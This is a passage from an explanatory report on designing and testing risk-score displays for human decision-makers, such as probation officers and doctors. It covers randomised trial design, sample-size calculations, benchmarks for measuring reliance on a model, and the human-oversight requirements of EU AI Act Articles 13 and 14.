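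**7. Flagging unusual cases (tested on lay people).** In the apartment experiments, a red message that named the odd feature improved people's price estimates. A display should also flag missing information. Kappen and colleagues recommend estimating a missing value from the patient's other details, but readers should still know that the value is an estimate. At the Allegheny County hotline, the software counted missing facts as zeros without showing that it had done so.

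**8. Further detail should go behind a link (inferred).** Seeing a model's coefficients made lay people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Court staff in Pennsylvania ranked the most detailed display highest, although the detail made no detectable difference to their estimates. A link lets staff look up the facts behind a score when they need them, and the agency can record how often they do.

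### Rewriting "HIGH RISK 9/10"

Suppose that a probation officer has to decide how often someone should report, and the screen shows "HIGH RISK 9/10". The person is the one from the earlier example, with a 20% risk of a new arrest within two years. A better display, placed below the facts of the case, would be:

> **How often should this person report?**
>
> Of people on probation in this county with this score, 20% have a new arrest for any offence within two years, and 80% do not.
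>
> Average for everyone on probation in this county: 10%
>
> The score already counts age and criminal record. It does not count work, housing or treatment.
>
> *Show the facts used*

| Change | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" replaces "9/10" | A reader can mistake a decile for a 90% chance | Inferred |
| "HIGH RISK" goes | It covers groups with average risks from 13 to 33%, and no set response depends on it | Inferred |
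| The display names the decision | The officer might otherwise use the score for something else, such as revoking probation | Opinion |
| It states the outcome, period and group | "High risk" could refer to violence or to a missed appointment | Inferred |
| It gives both 20% and 80% | Mentioning only one of them can influence the decision | Framing tested, remedy inferred |
| It adds the average | The officer can see that the risk is above average, but still far from certain | Inferred |
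| It lists what the score counts | An officer who raises the estimate because of an old conviction counts it twice | Inferred |
| The facts move behind a link | Detail can distract from an unusual case | Inferred |

The new display will probably make this person seem less dangerous, because juvenile-court officials on average took "high" to mean 51%. That would correct a mistake, but officers may see the change as leniency unless someone explains it. The new display also leaves out the person's rank, which an agency would still need to allocate limited places on a programme.

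The display includes no recommendation because the agency in this example has not set a threshold. If the agency's policy were monthly reporting at 15% or above, the display could show that policy and link to it.

### Setting up the test

A test should randomly assign half the staff to the old display and half to the new one, and show both groups the same cases and scores. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must then come from the display. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this design in their apartment experiments, and their surprising results led them to recommend testing with users rather than trusting a designer's intuition.

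Randomising people is better than randomising cases, because someone who learns something from the new display will remember it when the old one appears. This is why the first Utrecht trial randomised 79 anaesthetists, rather than their patients, to a display with or without the risks. If colleagues discuss their cases, it may be better to randomise whole offices. An agency that wants every office to have the new display eventually can introduce it in random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting.

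The test needs cases where the model is known to be wrong. Ordinary outcomes can't supply them, because one arrest does not prove a 20% estimate wrong. Researchers can take closed cases and give the model a faulty record, for example by deleting three convictions that still appear in the file. They should do this only in an exercise, because a false score in a live case could harm someone. They should also tell participants how accurate the exercise's scores are. Otherwise, people who follow a wrong score may be acting sensibly on what the researchers told them, which was Collins's objection to the student-grade experiments.

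If half of the scores in a test were wrong, staff might learn to distrust a tool that is usually right. A more realistic share of errors avoids this, and researchers can weight the results to match the model's real error rate.

Agreement with the model is a poor measure of a display's success. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. With the old display, staff override it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right, so they make 8 + 72 = 80 correct decisions. With the new display, they override it in 55% and 12% of those cases, so they make 11 + 70.4 = 81.4 correct decisions. They decide better, even though their agreement with the model falls from 84% to 79.4%. Satisfaction also matters, because staff may ignore a display they dislike, but measuring it can't replace counting correct decisions.

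A live trial should measure outcomes as well as decisions, because a display can change decisions without improving outcomes, as the first Utrecht trial showed. Kappen and colleagues also recommend calculating the scores for the comparison group without showing them. Researchers can then check whether the display changed decisions more for high-risk patients, as it should.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

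A score of 81 correct decisions out of 100 is hard to judge without knowing how many were possible. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and knows how reliable the person and the model are in each kind of case. The *baseline* is the score from always following the model or always following the person's own judgement, whichever is higher. The *benchmark* is the ideal user's score from choosing between the model's recommendation and the person's judgement case by case.

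Suppose an officer and a model each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on 70 and are right in 60 of these. They disagree on 30, and the model is right in 20 of these. Always following the model gives 80 correct decisions, which is the baseline.

Suppose that in 10 of the 30 disagreements, the file contains an important fact the model did not use. The officer is right in 8 of those 10, but in only 2 of the other 20. An ideal user would side with the officer in the 10 cases and with the model in the 20, which gives 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 correct decisions.

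The real officer sides with the model in 15 of the 30 disagreements, picked more or less at random, and gets 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 right, which is 11 short of the benchmark. An ideal user who also had to side with the model exactly 15 times would get 82. Guo and colleagues would therefore attribute 4 of the 11 to following the model too rarely (*reliance loss*) and 7 to following it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*).

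The figure of 4 can be misleading, though. If the officer sided with the model 20 times instead of 15, but still chose those cases at random, the score would rise by less than 2. Most of the improvement depends on picking the right cases, so a display that pointed out the missing fact would probably help more than training the officer to trust the model.

The same split can change how researchers interpret an experiment. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal user would have gained almost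 nothing by considering their judgements as well.

A calculation before the experiment can reveal such a problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a doctor deciding on a biopsy, who scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless one and 0.5 for not doing one. The paper estimates from hospital data that a doctor who used the patient's information perfectly would score about 0.12 points more per patient, or roughly 25%, than one who made the same decision for every patient. An explanation of the model's prediction can help real people get closer to that ideal score but can't raise it, because the software derives the explanation from information the ideal doctor already has.

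People can get much less from a model's predictions than an ideal user would. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available to an ideal user. People's unaided decisions contained about 15%, and their decisions after seeing the predictions contained about 30%. A more accurate model would not necessarily close such a gap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the important quantity is the value of the model's output when combined with what the person knows.

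The benchmark is an estimate. If every case is different, calculating it from the known outcomes will make the ideal user look perfect. Researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they set aside. A professional may also know something that nobody recorded, such as how a caller sounded on the phone, and could then beat the benchmark.

### How many people a test needs

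Suppose that an agency wants to detect a rise in correct overrides from 40% to 55%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the displays are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With one judgement per person, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170 people

The 1.96 comes from the 5%, the 0.84 from the 80%, and the middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance.

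Few agencies can spare 340 staff, so each person would normally judge several cases. But some people override readily and others hardly ever, so four judgements from one person are less informative than one judgement from each of four people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (judgements per person − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If each person judges four cases where the model is wrong and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs 272 judgements, or 68 people. Ignoring the correlation would give 43 people, which is too few. Adding more cases per person helps less and less, and with this ρ the number can never fall below 34.

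The test must also be able to detect harm, which takes more people. If the model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, a rise in correct overrides from 40% to 55% adds 3 correct decisions. A rise in needless overrides from 10% to 13.75% in the other 80 cases would add 3 wrong decisions and cancel the gain. Detecting that rise takes about 1,160 judgements per group if each comes from a different person. If each person judges 16 such cases and ρ is again 0.2, the multiplier is 4 and each group needs about 290 people. A test with 68 people per group could easily detect the benefit but miss an equally large harm.

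These figures do not account for the choice of cases. If everyone judges the same four faulty scores, the result may depend on something peculiar to those four, so drawing each person's cases from a larger pool is safer.

The same correction applies to live trials. The 79 anaesthetists in Utrecht treated 12,032 patients, or about 152 each. Even with a ρ of 0.01, those patients would provide about as much information as 4,800 independent ones.

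### Guidance from courts and medicine

Medical guidance is more specific than court guidance about how to write a risk, though court guidance covers more fully who should decide what counts as a high risk. Trevena and colleagues, a group of 14 experts, advise designers to keep the same denominator throughout, to prefer a denominator of 100 over 10,000, and to consider how comfortable readers are with numbers and graphs. Their advice is about informing patients, so applying it to judges is an inference. They also report that patients understand numbers better than words but some prefer words, a conflict similar to the one over categories in court.

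Garrett and Monahan consider the research on graphs in criminal justice inconclusive and concentrate on procedure. They suggest that a recommendation could be the default, with judges giving reasons when they depart from it. They also want judges to get feedback on how they use the tool, and independent researchers to have access to the data. One Virginia judge, explaining why the risk worksheets got so little attention, told them, "I also don't go to psychics." Evidence of how often the tool and the judge had each been right might change that judge's mind, but a new format is unlikely to do so.

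Both fields lean towards recommending an action, but Spencer and colleagues see a difficulty when patients want different things. Nearly everyone wants to avoid nausea after an operation, so one recommendation can suit most patients. But a cancer treatment may extend life while reducing its quality, and patients can reasonably disagree about whether to accept that. In court, the trade-off is between one person's liberty and other people's safety, so the case for setting it publicly is stronger than the case for leaving it to each judge or to a software company.

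Workshop participants also raised the concern that a prediction could make people focus too much on the outcome it measures, as seems to have happened when lay people had a risk score when judging loan applications. Neither field's guidance includes a well-tested remedy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, displays for some uses will have to meet legal requirements. The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for decisions about public benefits, credit, policing and justice. *Article 13*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe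 how the system performs for particular groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the law calls automation bias;
- disregard or override its output, or stop the system.

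Neither article prescribes a format or requires an experiment on users. But Article 14 is about what the people overseeing the system are able to do. If a provider printed "HIGH RISK 9/10" on the screen and put the observed arrest rates in the manual, its claim to have supplied the necessary information would be weak if officers still took the score for a 90% chance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check such requirements. A randomised test of the display would be some of the most direct evidence a provider could offer.

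The easiest way to make people "aware" of over-reliance is a written warning, but tests of the Wisconsin warnings suggest that this would do little good and could do harm. Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, so a provider could make staff wary of the system without checking whether they still follow it when it is right.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets these dates:

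| Systems | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as public benefits and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring display for years, while a welfare office would have to make its own display comply by 2030.

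The regulation attributes the changes partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to show providers how to comply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to make the drafting of those standards more open.
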